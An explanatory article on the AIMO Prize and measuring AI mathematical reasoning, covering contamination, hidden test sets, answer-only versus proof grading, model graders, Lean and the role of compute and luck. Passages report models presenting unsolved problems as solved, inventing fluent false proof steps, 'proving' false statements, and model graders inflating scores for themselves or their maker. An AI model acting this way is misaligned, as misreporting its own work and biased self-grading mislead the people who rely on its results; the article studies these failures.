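# What the AI Mathematical Olympiad Prize shows about measuring AI reasoning

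## What does the AIMO Prize test, and how does it keep its problems unseen?

The AI Mathematical Olympiad Prize (AIMO) is a $10 million fund that the trading firm XTX Markets launched in November 2023. Its aim, according to XTX Markets' *$10mn AI Mathematical Olympiad Prize Launches*, is a publicly shared artificial intelligence model that can win a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO), the yearly world contest for school students. A $5 million grand prize goes to the first publicly shared model that enters an AIMO-approved competition and performs at gold-medal standard. Up to $5 million more is for progress prizes, which reward steps toward that goal. The mathematicians Timothy Gowers and Terence Tao, both Fields Medal winners, sit on the AIMO advisory committee.

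Three progress rounds have run so far, ending in 2024, 2025 and 2026 (AIMO1, AIMO2 and AIMO3). All three took place on Kaggle, a website where machine-learning engineers compete for prizes.

Under the AIMO Prize's rules for AIMO1, winners had to publish their code, methodology, data and model parameters (the numbers a model learns in training) to receive their prize money. Numina, which won the round, released a collection of more than 800,000 competition problems with solutions, according to PR Newswire's *First AI Mathematical Olympiad Progress Prize Won By Team Numina* (2024). By 2026 the organisers also required training reports from winning teams, according to the Fields Model Initiative's *AIMO Interpretability Challenge*.

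This matters for measurement as well as for sharing. Outsiders can rerun a winning model, and they can search the data its team added for problems that look too much like the test. They usually can't search everything, though. Most teams start from a model that some company has already trained on a vast body of text, and few companies publish that text. (A proof-writing contest that the AIMO Prize (2026) announced in June 2026 admits only three families of fully open models.)

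### From an olympiad paper to a Kaggle round

IMO contestants get six problems over two days and must write a full proof for each. Graders award up to seven points per problem, for a maximum of 42, and an incomplete argument can earn partial credit. One contestant in IMO's *Team Score Distribution* (2026) scored 7, 0, 4, 7, 7 and 1, a total of 26, and won a silver medal.

Those odd points can decide a medal. Nvidia's Nemotron system took part officially in IMO 2026, and *An Open Recipe for IMO Gold* (2026) gives its marks from the official graders: full credit on four problems and a single point on each of the other two. That makes 30, and gold began at 29. Without the two points for unfinished work, the system would have missed gold by one. (A gold-level score isn't enough for the grand prize, which also requires a publicly shared model and an approved competition.)

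In a Kaggle round, each team uploads a program that contains its model. Kaggle runs the program on its own machines, without internet access, and gives it 50 problems as text. The program returns one whole number per problem. The team gets a point for each number that matches the official answer. There is no partial credit, and no one grades the reasoning.

This format restricts what setters can ask. "Prove that no such number exists" has no numerical answer, so a setter has to find a question that is still hard when the answer must be a number, such as the sum of all the values that satisfy some condition. AIMO1 asked for the remainder after division by 1,000, as a contestant noted in *02 Data Understanding*, so there were 1,000 possible answers. AIMO3 raised that to 100,000. A blind guess was very unlikely to be right in either case, but the wider range also makes a faulty argument less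 likely to produce the right number by accident.

| | AIMO1 (2024) | AIMO2 (2025) | AIMO3 (2026) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Difficulty | Intermediate school contests, below IMO level | National olympiad | National olympiad to IMO |
| Answers | 0 to 999 | 0 to 999 | 0 to 99,999 |
| Hardware | One P100 or two T4 graphics processors | Four L4 graphics processors | One H100 graphics processor |
| Time for 50 problems | 9 hours | 5 hours | 5 hours |
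| Teams | 1,161 | Over 2,200 | Over 4,000 |
| Winner | Numina | NemoSkills (Nvidia) | Unconfirmed |
| Winning private score | 29/50 | 34/50 | Unconfirmed; from 41.5 to 46.5 |

The first two winning scores are well established. *How NuminaMath Won the 1st AIMO Progress Prize*, by Numina's partner Hugging Face, reports a score of 29 out of 50 on the private test set. The AIMO1 problems were comparable to the exams the United States uses to pick candidates for its IMO team, according to AIhub's *cmu math teams innovative approach secures 2nd place at the aimo prize* (2024). A year later, Nvidia's seven-person team solved 34 harder problems in five hours, according to the company's *Math Test?*.

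Numina won $131,072 for first place, and Nvidia's team won $262,144. In AIMO1, the top five teams shared $253,952, and the rest of a pool of about $1.05 million was reserved for the first team to score at least 47 out of 50 on both of Kaggle's leaderboards. If no team did, the money rolled over to the next year.

The winning private score in AIMO3 can only be estimated, at 41.5 to 46.5. Kosuke Nakago, who competed for the company Sakana AI, says that the prize for reaching 47 was $1.5 million and that no team reached it (Nakago (2026), in *Easy to Guess, Hard to Verify*). Nakago's teammate Hiroshi Yoshihara reports that they scored 43 on the public leaderboard and 41.5 on the private one (Yoshihara (2026), in *SOTAのさらに先へ*). The winner must have scored at least 41.5 and, if Nakago is right, less than 47. Half points are possible because Kaggle ran each AIMO3 submission twice and averaged the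 scores.

Another contestant, Nitarach (2026), gives a more exact figure for AIMO3 in *Model Capability Dominates*, but it may not be a private score. The paper lists 46 beside the earlier rounds' winning scores of 29 and 34, and labels it only the "top leaderboard score". If 46 comes from the public leaderboard, comparing it with the earlier private scores exaggerates the last jump.

The figures reported for AIMO3's prize money are also hard to reconcile. Japan's National Institute of Informatics says in *Fields Model Day with AIMO Winners and Organisers* (2026) that the competition awarded over $2.5 million, but $1.5 million went unclaimed. The institute may have been counting the money on offer.

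### Why old problems make bad tests

Contamination is the presence of test problems, or close copies of them, in a model's training data. It can happen without anyone cheating, because developers train language models on text from the web, which includes many olympiad problems with worked solutions. A model trained on a problem and its solution may be able to reproduce the answer, or at least the key trick, but fail on a new problem of the same difficulty, in which case its score overstates what it can do.

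MathArena, a project at ETH Zurich that tests language models on mathematics contests, tried to measure the size of this effect on the American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME). The AIME has whole-number answers and had become a standard test for AI. MathArena compared models' scores on the 2024 problems, which had been online for a year, with their scores on the new 2025 problems.

Because one year's exam may be harder than another's, the researchers used human contestants' scores to compare models' results across years. They found where each model's 2025 score would have ranked among that year's contestants, then took the 2024 score at the same percentile as the model's expected score on the older exam. Most models beat this expectation on AIME 2024 by roughly 10 to 20 percentage points, and a preview version of Alibaba's QwQ-32B beat it by nearly 60. The researchers concluded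 that most leading models had seen the 2024 problems and that the set was no longer fit for testing them.

Some of the 10 to 20 points may not be contamination. A year's AIME has 30 problems, so 10 points is three problems, which could be luck for any single model. But luck would scatter the models on both sides of the line, and most of them fell on the same side. A more serious worry is that the comparison corrects only for what humans find hard. If the 2024 paper had more topics that suit language models, they would all have looked better on it without having seen any of the problems. That could plausibly account for a few points, but not for anything close to 60.

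Contestants in AIMO3 had the same problem when testing their own systems. Yoshihara's team found that gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model from OpenAI (one that anyone can download and run), scored about 98% on AIME 2025. Those problems were old by then, so the team couldn't tell how much of the score reflected ability. They assembled 285 other problems, mostly from recent contests, including some from the Japanese olympiad that they hoped would be absent from the English-language training data. On this set, the same model was right on about 73% of its attempts. The gap between the two scores doesn't measure contamination alone, because the team had also picked harder problems. They needed harder problems anyway, since a test on which every serious entrant scores 98% would have been useless to them.

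### New problems and two hidden sets

AIMO keeps its problems unseen by writing them from scratch. The organisers promised 100 new problems for AIMO2 and wanted them to be "AI hard", meaning that brute-force calculation and guesswork should not be enough to solve them (announcement quoted in Rute (2024), *2nd AIMO Progress Prize*). AIMO3 had 110 original problems. The organisers published ten as reference examples of the style and split the other 100 into two sets of 50.

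Kaggle calls these the public and private sets, which is confusing because contestants can read neither. Only the scores on the public set are public during the contest. A team uploads its program, waits some hours, sees how many of the 50 public problems it got right, and tries again. Kaggle runs the programs on the private set only after the contest closes, and those results decide the ranking and the prizes. A team can therefore tune its system to the public problems for months, deliberately or not, but not to the private ones.

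In AIMO2, the Nvidia team's public score stopped improving in the last days, but its model then came first on the private set, with a higher score than it had achieved in public. Nvidia takes this as a sign that the model hadn't overfitted, or adapted to the peculiarities of the public problems. Overfitting would tend to lower the private score, but 50 problems is a small sample. For a model that solves 68% of problems of this kind, the score on a random set of 50 has a standard deviation of about 3.3 points, so a gain of two or three would be very weak evidence.

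There is better evidence that testing models on unseen problems provides information that published results don't. Nitarach cites the organisers' figures for gpt-oss-120b and Nemotron-Cascade-2-30B-A3B, a smaller open model whose developers reported gold-medal performance on the 2025 IMO. gpt-oss-120b did better on both AIMO3 sets, with anywhere from one to 100 attempts per problem. Nitarach concludes that ability on one set of problems does not carry over to another. That goes a bit far, because the IMO requires proofs for human graders, while AIMO3 requires numerical answers. Still, anyone who had chosen between the two models by the reported medal would have chosen the one that did worse on AIMO3.

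### Where the defence is weak

Each score on the public leaderboard reveals some information about the answers to the public problems. Nitarach made 42 submissions. A whole-number score between 0 and 50 carries at most log₂ 51 ≈ 5.7 bits of information, so 42 scores carry at most about 240 bits. Fifty answers between 0 and 99,999 amount to about 830 bits. Even with a perfect decoding scheme, one team would therefore fall far short of recovering all the answers, and those it did recover would not help on the private set.

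The leak that matters comes from teams keeping whichever version scored best in public. Some of those high scores are partly luck, since the same program can score differently from one run to the next. With thousands of teams copying each other's published programs, the top of the public leaderboard fills up with lucky runs. Nakago reports a big reshuffle between the public and final AIMO3 rankings. The private set corrects for this luck, so a private score of 44 is stronger evidence than a public score of 44.

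Originality is harder to guarantee than secrecy. A setter can write a problem that has never appeared in print but still depends on an idea used in hundreds of old solutions. MathArena's researchers searched the web for forerunners of the AIME 2025 problems and found that eight of the 30 had already appeared in similar form, although the setters had presumably meant them to be new. A model that solves such a problem by adapting a solution it remembers is doing something useful, as good contestants also do, but it isn't doing the kind of reasoning a new problem is meant to require. The AIMO3 organisers evidently worry about this. In the Fields Model Initiative's challenge, researchers are asked to distinguish submitted models that solve problems robustly from those that rely on a spurious pattern, which the organisers detect with altered versions of the problems.

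Keeping the problems secret also prevents outsiders from judging how hard they are, whether the wording is clear or whether the official answers are correct. Outsiders can see only the ten reference problems and have to trust the organisers about the rest. MathArena's researchers make this complaint about private benchmarks in general.

There is some indirect evidence that the official answers, at least, are mostly correct. Nitarach reports that, in the organisers' analysis, existing models given many attempts at each problem solved all but one across both AIMO3 sets. With 100,000 possible answers, a model is very unlikely to match a wrong official answer by chance, so the list can't contain many errors unless the setters and models made the same mistakes.

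The problems also become harder to keep secret as they are used. To learn how closed commercial models compare, the organisers have to give the problems to a company's system, as happened when OpenAI's o3-preview was tested on the AIMO2 set. After that, their secrecy depends on the company.

### Fresh public contests as an alternative

MathArena avoids most of these difficulties by using problems from real contests that have just taken place. Its researchers run the models on the problems as soon as they are available and publish the results. Anyone can read the problems, repeat the test and dispute an answer. Human contestants have sat the same paper, so the models' scores can be compared with theirs. Because the problems are already public, the researchers can test closed models as easily as open ones, whereas an AIMO round covers only what a team can run on Kaggle's hardware.

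MathArena's problems are clean only for models whose training ended before the contest, and a model released six months later may well have been trained on the solutions. AIMO can give its hidden set to a newer model and still get a meaningful score, provided the problems haven't leaked. MathArena also has to use contest problems as they were written. The setters wrote them for teenagers and had no reason to check whether a language model would recognise an earlier version of a problem, which led to the eight AIME forerunners.

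But working in the open has let MathArena go further in grading than Kaggle's format allows. For the 2026 USA Mathematical Olympiad, a proof contest, *Beyond Benchmarks* (2026) reports writing a detailed marking scheme for each of the six problems, running the models' proofs through an automated grader, and then checking every solution by hand.

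## Does a correct final answer show correct reasoning?

People can check every proof by hand when a few models attempt six problems. AIMO3 had over 4,000 teams and 50 problems in each hidden set, so even one submission per team meant about 200,000 solutions. For *The Open Proof Corpus*, Dekoninck, Petrov and colleagues (2025) needed 13 judges to mark about 5,000 proofs, and the judges only had to decide whether each was correct.

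Final-answer grading avoids nearly all of this work. A program compares two whole numbers, costs almost nothing to run and gives the same mark every time. Expert judges are less consistent. When two of them marked the same proof for the Open Proof Corpus, they agreed 90.4% of the time. *Beyond Benchmarks* reports that even with looser answer formats, such as fractions and formulas, MathArena's answer-checking program and a language model gave different verdicts on fewer than 1% of answers.

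A model can reach the right number by bad reasoning. Kevin Buzzard, a mathematician who advises AIMO, wrote in Rute's discussion thread that an unproved answer to a proof question may deserve zero points. But he added that AIMO chooses problems where "getting the right answer is supposed to be hard", so a correct answer is some evidence of correct reasoning. How strong that evidence is depends on whether there is an easier way to get the answer.

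### Guessing from a pattern

Joining every pair of points on a circle with a straight line, called a chord, divides the circle into regions. If no three chords cross at the same spot inside the circle, one, two, three, four and five points give 1, 2, 4, 8 and 16 regions. The number doubles with each added point up to the fifth, but six points give 31 regions rather than 32.

The true number of regions is one for the undivided circle, plus one for each chord and one for each crossing. With n points, there are n(n − 1)/2 chords. Each set of four points produces exactly one crossing, so there are n(n − 1)(n − 2)(n − 3)/24 crossings. Six points therefore give 1 + 15 + 15 = 31 regions.

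If a problem asks about five points, a model that uses the false doubling rule will correctly answer 16 and get full marks. For 17 points, the same rule gives 65,536 instead of 2,517, so final-answer grading would mark it wrong.

A more careful guesser would get the right answer. Suppose a model writes a program to count the regions for one to eight points, which gives 1, 2, 4, 8, 16, 31, 57 and 99. It takes the differences between neighbouring numbers, then the differences between those, and so on, until the fourth row of differences is all ones. Continuing the table to 30 points gives the correct answer, 27,841. The solution doesn't explain why the fourth row stays constant, so it isn't a proof, but it would earn full marks in an AIMO round.

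AIMO3's wider range of answers doesn't help with this, because the model in the example isn't guessing blindly.

Setters can choose problems in which small cases mislead or are too slow to compute, but doing so every time is difficult. One of the ten AIMO2 reference problems concerns three airlines that fly from an island every 100, 120 and 150 days. It asks for the longest run of days without a flight that is guaranteed whatever the airlines' schedules. In Rute's thread, Alex Meiburg pointed out that a program could try all the schedules, and Terence Tao estimated that this would take about seven million calculations, which is easily feasible. Trying every case is valid reasoning, unlike extending a pattern, but it requires little of the mathematical insight that the organisers wanted to test.

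Turning a proof problem into one with a numerical answer can also remove most of the difficulty. A geometry problem from the 2024 selection test for the US team asks for a proof that a certain angle is 45°. *Towards Robust Mathematical Reasoning* (Luong, Hwang and colleagues, 2025) adapts it by renaming the points and asking for a third of the angle. A model could now draw the figure with coordinates, measure the angle and answer 15.

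### How far answers and proofs diverge

The most direct evidence comes from reading the proofs behind correct answers. Dekoninck and colleagues selected the model solutions to 112 final-answer problems that reached the correct answer, then had judges check the proofs. The judges were former IMO contestants or had reached the last stages of national selection. Three models had similar final-answer scores, but when the researchers also required a valid proof, the score of Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro fell by 8% and that of OpenAI's o3 fell by almost 30%.

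The researchers estimate, from how often two judges disagreed, that each judge was wrong about 5% of the time. If judges reject good proofs at that rate, their mistakes could account for much of Gemini's 8% loss, but o3's loss is far too large to explain that way.

Luong and colleagues at Google DeepMind built IMO-Bench, a set of tests that uses separate problems for answers and proofs. The answer set has 400 altered problems from past olympiads. The proof set has 30 basic problems and 30 advanced ones, 18 of which were new. Human experts marked each proof from zero to seven.

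| Model | Answers | Basic proofs | Advanced proofs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini Deep Think (IMO version) | 80.0% | 89.0% | 65.7% |
| Grok 4 | 73.1% | 46.7% | 18.6% |
| GPT-5 | 65.6% | 59.0% | 20.0% |
| o3 | 61.1% | 54.8% | 20.5% |
| DeepSeek R1 | 60.8% | 29.0% | 3.8% |

Grok 4's fall from 73.1% to 18.6% looks dramatic, but it mixes two effects. The advanced proof problems are harder than many in the answer set, so scores would have fallen even if nobody had asked for proofs. Deep Think actually did better on the basic proofs than on the answers. (Google also used these tests while developing Deep Think, so its scores are weaker evidence than the others.)

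Comparing models with each other is more informative, since they all faced the same problems. DeepSeek R1 and o3 had almost the same answer scores, but o3 scored nearly twice as high on the basic proofs and more than five times as high on the advanced ones. The answer scores alone gave no reason to expect this gap.

*MathArena* (Balunovic, Dekoninck and colleagues, 2025) found a similar gap between final-answer and proof scores on new contests. GPT-5 averaged 91.3% across four final-answer contests, but no model reached 40% on the proofs of the 2025 IMO.

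### From 5% to 95% in a year

These results date from 2025. Since then, the leading models have quickly become far better at proofs, as MathArena's tests on the USA Mathematical Olympiad (USAMO) show.

Petrov, Dekoninck and colleagues (2025), in *Proof or Bluff?*, gave 11 models the six problems of the 2025 USAMO, with four attempts at each. Two experts marked every solution out of seven. Seven of the models scored below 5%. Gemini 2.5 Pro got about 25%, and the best result, 30%, came from a DeepSeek model released two months after the contest. (MathArena's papers disagree about whether Gemini was available before the problems were public, so the starting point for measuring progress is either 5% or 25%.)

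The models almost always presented the problem as solved. They often checked a statement for a few small numbers and then treated it as true for all numbers, which is the mistake in the circle example. A model called QwQ worked out that every even number satisfied the condition in Problem 5, but gave its answer as 2. This error seems to come directly from training on final answers, and the researchers attribute it to a method that rewards models for putting a single answer in a box.

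A year later, MathArena repeated the exercise with the 2026 USAMO. OpenAI's GPT-5.4 scored 95.2%. Its successor, GPT-5.5, scored 98.2%, losing three of 168 points over four attempts at the exam.

Some language models can now write olympiad proofs, and it would be wrong to assume that a leading model's correct answers probably have bad reasoning behind them. But answer scores still don't show which models can write proofs. Gemini 3.1 Pro beat GPT-5.4 on MathArena's final-answer problems, by 85.8% to 82.3%, but scored 21 points lower on the USAMO proofs. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 was four points behind GPT-5.4 on answers and 48 behind on proofs. MathArena's researchers warn that the USAMO's six problems are too few to rank models reliably. That may partly explain the 21-point gap, but it's hard to explain the 48-point gap the same way.

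The objection is also stronger for open-weight models, the kind that AIMO tests. The best one in the 2026 comparison, DeepSeek-v4-Pro, scored 60.7% on the USAMO. Open models can do better when run inside a system designed to check their own proofs. Another DeepSeek model run this way scored 86% on the 2025 Putnam, an undergraduate contest, and the contest's official graders marked its work.

Even a near-perfect olympiad score doesn't show that a model can tell whether a statement is true, because contestants know that any statement they are asked to prove is true. MathArena's researchers also took results from recent research papers, altered them to make them false, and asked models to prove them. GPT-5.4 can write excellent proofs of true statements, but it avoided claiming a proof of these false ones only 37.7% of the time. The rate was 71.7% for GPT-5.5 and below 20% for many of the other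 models.

### Who grades the proofs?

Checking a natural-language proof requires a reader who can follow it and notice what is missing. Expert readers are expensive, and Lauren Williams, a Harvard mathematician who helped organise a test of AI on research problems, calls grading such solutions "a painful, thankless task" in Scientific American's *AI scores a 'C–' on its hardest math test yet*.

Using a language model to grade proofs saves money, but it worked badly at first. On the 2025 USAMO, Petrov and colleagues gave three model graders the marking scheme and a correct solution. OpenAI's o3-mini gave its own proofs 19.5 points out of 42, while human experts had given them 0.9. The more capable o4-mini came closer to the human scores but gave OpenAI's models 41.3% more points than it should have, relative to models from other companies.

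Luong and colleagues got better results from a grader built on Gemini 2.5 Pro. Across 14 public models, the grader's average scores on the advanced problems had a correlation of 0.93 with the experts' scores. That is high enough to rank most models roughly correctly, but it is much weaker evidence that the grader scores any single proof accurately, because errors in both directions cancel out in an average. When the researchers asked models to sort individual proofs into four grades, without a marking scheme or a reference solution, the best model chose the right grade 54% of the time.

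By 2026 MathArena was using three models as a jury. For the three contestants whose scores the researchers break down by judge, the jury's totals were within one percentage point of the final marks, but individual judges were sometimes far off. Gemini 3.1 Pro gave itself 85.7% when the final mark was 74.4%, and gave Claude 66.1% when the final mark was 47.0%. GPT-5.4 was the most accurate judge. The close agreement between jury and humans may overstate the jury's accuracy a little, because the humans were reviewing the models' grades and may have let some doubtful ones stand.

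In a contest with prize money, however, teams would have a strong incentive to find arguments that the grading model would accept, whether or not they are valid. Human reviewers would have to catch the invalid ones, which would bring back much of the cost.

### Proofs that a computer checks

Lean is a programming language for writing proofs that a computer can check step by step. A mathematician or a model writes the theorem as a formal statement, then writes a proof in the same language. Lean rejects the proof if any step doesn't follow from the earlier ones.

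The guarantee covers only the formal statement. If someone leaves out a condition when translating a problem from English, Lean may accept a correct proof of a different, much easier theorem. A person therefore has to compare the translation with the original, though reading a statement is far quicker than reading a proof.

Lean users argued about this when XTX Markets announced the prize in November 2023, much of it in the online discussion *AI Math Olympiad Prize* (2023). The rules required models to read problems in the same form as human contestants and to write solutions that people could read. In that discussion, David Renshaw still thought the best route to a gold medal was to work in formal mathematics throughout.

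Buzzard defended the use of ordinary language. On the first day of the 2023 IMO, two of the three problems asked contestants to determine a set of numbers, and Buzzard had never worked out how to express such a task formally. This is hard because a formal system needs a rule for what counts as an answer. If the problem is to find all whole numbers with some property, "the set of all whole numbers with that property" is correct but useless, and a human grader immediately gives it zero.

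Miroslav Olšák suggested a compromise in which a person checks the answer and a computer checks the proof. He also suggested listing, for each problem, the operations that an answer may use. Buzzard thought it simpler to ask for a solution in ordinary language. That was a reasonable choice for a public contest because it let thousands of teams enter without learning Lean. It also meant that AIMO had no easy way to check reasoning in its progress rounds, which is partly why it marked only the final number.

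Google DeepMind's AlphaProof applied the formal route to the 2024 IMO problems. People translated the problems into Lean by hand, language models suggested answers to the "determine" problems, and AlphaProof then searched for proofs. According to Rute, it solved three problems with three days of computing, whereas human contestants get two sessions of four and a half hours. Epoch AI's *We didn't learn much from the IMO* credits AlphaProof with four, probably because it includes a geometry problem that a companion system solved. Four complete solutions are worth 28 points, a silver-medal score.

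For a while, general-purpose language models writing proofs in English did much better than systems writing them in Lean. Dekoninck and colleagues found in 2025 that Gemini 2.5 Pro wrote correct natural-language proofs for almost 83% of problems from the Putnam, while the best model working in Lean solved less than 8%. That gap has since closed at olympiad level, at least for specialised systems. In 2026, Axiom Math's AxiomProver produced Lean-checked proofs of all six IMO problems.

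Research mathematics was still much harder to formalise. In MathArena's spring 2026 tests, GPT-5.5 proved only 17% of 41 recent research results in Lean. Many of these need a lot of background theory that nobody has yet written in Lean, so a failure may have little to do with the reasoning in the proof. Stating the results correctly in Lean also takes care. In MathArena's tests, a language model translated each result, a human expert checked the translation, and a separate program checked that the models hadn't changed its meaning.

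### AIMO's own tests of reasoning

AIMO has started to grade proofs itself. The contest that AIMO Prize announced in June 2026 has six IMO-style problems, and experts grade the written solutions. Teams must build on the OLMo, SmolLM or Apertus families of models, whose developers publish training data as well as parameters, so outsiders can look for contamination in the base model too. But the test has six problems instead of 50, so luck on a single problem affects the score far more.

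The organisers don't appear to have published results by early December 2026. *FM-Pochi-32B*, a proof-writing model built on OLMo with resources from the Fields Model Initiative, provides some evidence of what such models can do. Former IMO competitors gave its solutions to the 2026 IMO 21 points out of 42, with full marks on three problems and zero on the others. That is a bronze-medal score, nine points behind Nvidia's Nemotron.

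The same model's attempt at Problem 3 of the 2025 IMO reached the correct final answer with a flawed proof. The problem is to find the smallest constant that works in a certain inequality, and the model correctly answered 4. It also gave a valid example as part of its argument. But its proof that 4 is always large enough depended on a false step, and the grader, in this case GPT-5.6 Sol, awarded two points out of seven. The same attempt would have received full marks in an AIMO progress round. The developers warn that the model can invent crucial steps in fluent prose, a fault they call "hallucinated rigor".

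AIMO's other project, the Interpretability Challenge, looks for bad reasoning inside the models. Researchers receive an AIMO problem and a model that entered AIMO3, and must decide whether the model's answer is robust. According to the Fields Model Initiative, the robust model is the highest-ranked entry that passes all of the organisers' checks, and the spurious one is the highest-ranked entry that failed their altered problems. Entrants can examine the models' internal workings, and approved projects can use up to 128 high-end graphics processors. A separate track covers models with fewer than 10 billion parameters. Submissions closed on October 25, 2026, and the workshop is on December 11, so the results may not be out until then.

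If some method does well, organisers could use it to find suspicious entries without paying anyone to read proofs. But an answer that is robust in this sense can still lack a proof. The model that extended the table of differences would also get the right number for 31 points on the circle, or 40, so changing the number of points wouldn't expose it. Changing a problem only catches a model whose pattern fails on the new version, and it takes a proof to rule out a pattern that just happens to hold.

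## How much of a score comes from hardware, repeated attempts and luck?

A model's score also depends on how much computing power it gets. In March 2025, AIMO and OpenAI tested o3-preview, which OpenAI had not yet released, on the 50 hidden problems used for AIMO2's public leaderboard. They ran it at three levels of computing power and compared it with the two best open entries. AIMO published the results that September as *The gap between commercial and open-source LLMs for Olympiad-level math is shrinking*.

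| System | Computing power | Score out of 50 |
|---|---|---|
| o3-preview | Low | 43 |
| o3-preview | Medium | 46 |
| o3-preview | High | 47 |
| o3-preview, counting second-ranked answers | High | 50 |
| Two best open entries | Kaggle's four L4 chips | 33 and 34 |
| The same two entries | Eight H100 chips | 35 and 35 |
| All Kaggle teams combined | Kaggle's four L4 chips | 47 |

Nitarach describes this as commercial models solving all 50 problems with enough computing power, but no setting scored 50 with one answer per problem.

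The combined score of 47 is also less impressive than it looks, because it counts every problem that at least one of over 2,200 teams solved. If every team had picked a number from 0 to 999 at random, there would have been an 89% chance that at least one was right on any given problem. Real wrong answers aren't random, and many teams ran similar programs, but with so many entries, some of the 47 could still have been solved by luck.

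The test only weakly supports AIMO's conclusion that the gap between open and commercial models is small after accounting for computing power. By their specifications, eight H100s have about 16 times the arithmetic speed and nearly seven times the memory of four L4s, and they cost far more to rent. Switching from the L4s to the H100s added one point to one entry's score and two to the other's, which could easily be luck. Both entries were still eight points behind o3-preview at its lowest setting.

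The comparison may be unfair to the open teams, who had chosen models that would run on L4s in five hours. With H100s from the start, they would probably have used larger models. But they had also been tuning their programs on these 50 problems for months, which OpenAI had not. Extra hardware alone doesn't explain the gap, but the test can't show how much a model built for that hardware would have narrowed it.

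### Finding the right answer and choosing it

On three problems, o3-preview had found the right answer but ranked another above it. Points lost in this way are called selection loss.

Researchers use a measure called pass@N, the share of problems that a model answers correctly in at least one of N attempts. A contest program can't submit all N answers, so it usually submits the most common one, a method called majority voting.

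Suppose a model gets the right answer to a problem in 30% of its attempts, gives one particular wrong answer in 40%, and scatters the rest over many other wrong answers. The chance that 20 attempts all miss is 0.7²⁰, or about 0.08%, so pass@20 for this problem is about 99.9%. But if the most common answer is the one submitted, the popular wrong answer gets eight votes on average and the right one only six. The right answer still wins about 30% of the time by luck, which is no better than a single attempt. With 100 attempts, it wins only about one time in nine.

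If each attempt had a 40% chance of giving the right answer and a 30% chance of giving the wrong one, voting would pick the right answer about 70% of the time with 20 attempts and nearly 90% with 100. More attempts therefore help voting when the right answer is the most likely one and hurt it when a wrong answer is, while pass@N goes up in both cases.

According to Nitarach, the AIMO3 organisers estimated pass@20 for gpt-oss-120b at about 45.5 out of 50 on the private set (95% confidence interval 43 to 48). Its pass@100 was about 49. Nakago gives 47 for pass@20, within that interval. So this open-weight model could find about as many right answers as the largest prize required, but no team submitted that many.

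Nakago calls such problems "easy to guess, hard to verify". Usually the only way to check an olympiad answer is to follow the whole argument. By contrast, the factors of a large number are hard to find but easy to check by multiplying them.

One alternative to voting is to have a model compare the attempts. Nvidia's team proposed GenSelect, in which a model reads several candidate solutions side by side and picks the best. Recursive self-aggregation gives the model several earlier attempts, asks for an improved solution, and repeats the process. Nakago cites a report that, with enough rounds, this method's results can approach pass@N. But each round takes time, and AIMO3 allowed an average of six minutes per problem.

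### The same program, 21 times

Nitarach measured how much luck affects a single AIMO3 score by submitting the same program 21 times. The program made up to eight attempts at each problem with gpt-oss-120b, stopped early if four gave the same answer, and gave more weight to attempts in which the model was more confident. The scores ranged from 34 to 42, with an average of 39.3 and a standard deviation of 1.7.

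Nitarach estimated that each run had a 5.6% chance of reaching a score of 42. If all 42 of Nitarach's submissions had been runs of this program, the chance of reaching that score at least once would have been about 91%. A leaderboard that shows only a team's best result would then overstate the program's average score by nearly three points.

Nitarach also tried many changes to the prompt, the instructions given to the model. Some told the model to start with small cases or to work backwards. Others gave different attempts different instructions, in the hope that the attempts' mistakes would differ. None reliably beat the original prompt. One that told the model to start by writing code scored a promising 41, but then scored 38 and 34.

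Most of these changes had only one run each. With this much variation, detecting a one-point improvement with reasonable confidence would take about 25 runs of a new prompt, and Nitarach had only 21 submissions left after the baseline runs. The experiments make a large gain from any of these prompts unlikely, but they could have missed a small one.

Changing the model made a much bigger difference. The smaller gpt-oss-20b, from the same family, averaged 31.0 over three runs with the same number of attempts. It scored 26 when Nitarach raised the number of attempts from eight to 32, probably because each attempt had less time. This suggests that better hardware helps mainly by making it possible to run a better model, rather than to run the same model more often.

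Nitarach's paper gives the selection loss as six points, measured between its best run and the organisers' pass@20, but that gap is 3.5 points (45.5 minus 42). Six is roughly the gap between the average run and pass@20, which is the fairer comparison because pass@20 is also an average.

Even so, some of those six points may not be selection loss. The organisers' figure allows 20 attempts per problem, while Nitarach's program made at most eight, so it may never have found the right answer to some problems. The organisers' figure is also for the private problem set, while Nitarach's scores appear to come from the public one.

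### An estimate that can't fail

Nitarach also tries to explain why varying the prompts didn't help. If attempts tend to go wrong together, eight votes are worth fewer than eight independent ones. The paper gives the effective number of votes as N/(1 + (N − 1)ρ), where N is the number of attempts and ρ is the average correlation between two of them. With ρ at 0.3, eight attempts are worth about 2.6 independent votes.

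The paper then estimates ρ problem by problem, gets a negative value in all 19 usable cases, and concludes that there was no correlation left for varied prompts to remove. If v of the N attempts are right and p = v/N, its estimate is:

ρ = [v(v − 1)/(N(N − 1)) − p²] / [p(1 − p)]

The numerator simplifies to −p(1 − p)/(N − 1), so the result is always −1/(N − 1), however many attempts are right. Eight attempts give −0.143 and sixteen give −0.067, and both values appear in the paper. Substituting this result into the formula for effective votes makes the denominator zero, so eight attempts would give infinitely many effective votes.

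The error comes from calculating p from the same attempts whose correlation the formula is meant to measure, so the negative values are not evidence that errors are independent. Whether wrong answers cluster on one number matters more for voting. Nitarach says that they scatter, but if they always did, a right answer would rarely lose a vote and there would be little selection loss.

### Why erratic programs win

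AIMO3 rewarded the highest scores, and a few points could make a large difference to the prize money. *Kaggle, 38/50 already via open models, $2M prize fund* (Deleted User 968128, 2025) reports that first place was worth about $270,000 and a score of 47 was worth nearly six times as much. Nakago argues that this prize structure favoured programs with erratic results over programs with better averages.

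In Nakago's illustration, 200 teams submit an erratic program and four of them reach 45, about as many as expected if the program averages 40 with a standard deviation of 2.5. A better program that averages 41 with a standard deviation of 1 would beat most of the 200 teams, but it would have almost no chance of winning because it would reach 45 only about once in 30,000 runs.

Kaggle averages two runs per submission, which reduces this effect but doesn't remove it. In the same example, the luckiest of the 200 teams would still typically average nearly 45.

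Much of the variation came from how programs used their time. They received the problems in random order and had to answer each before seeing the next. A program could spend too long on early problems and run short later, or move on too soon and finish with time left over. According to Nakago, the luckiest runs settled easy problems quickly, spent longer on medium ones, and got hard ones right in the first few attempts. Many teams tried to reduce the variation with speculative decoding, which leaves time for more attempts by having a small, fast model draft text for the large one to check.

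Nakago suggests showing programs all the problems at the start, which would remove most of the luck in managing time and make better use of expensive chips. Programs could also submit several answers, with a confidence for each. Nakago acknowledges that such changes could make the contest harder to understand or help teams extract answers from the leaderboard. A simpler option would be to rerun the leading entries. Averaging ten runs of each would cut a standard deviation of 1.7 to about 0.5.

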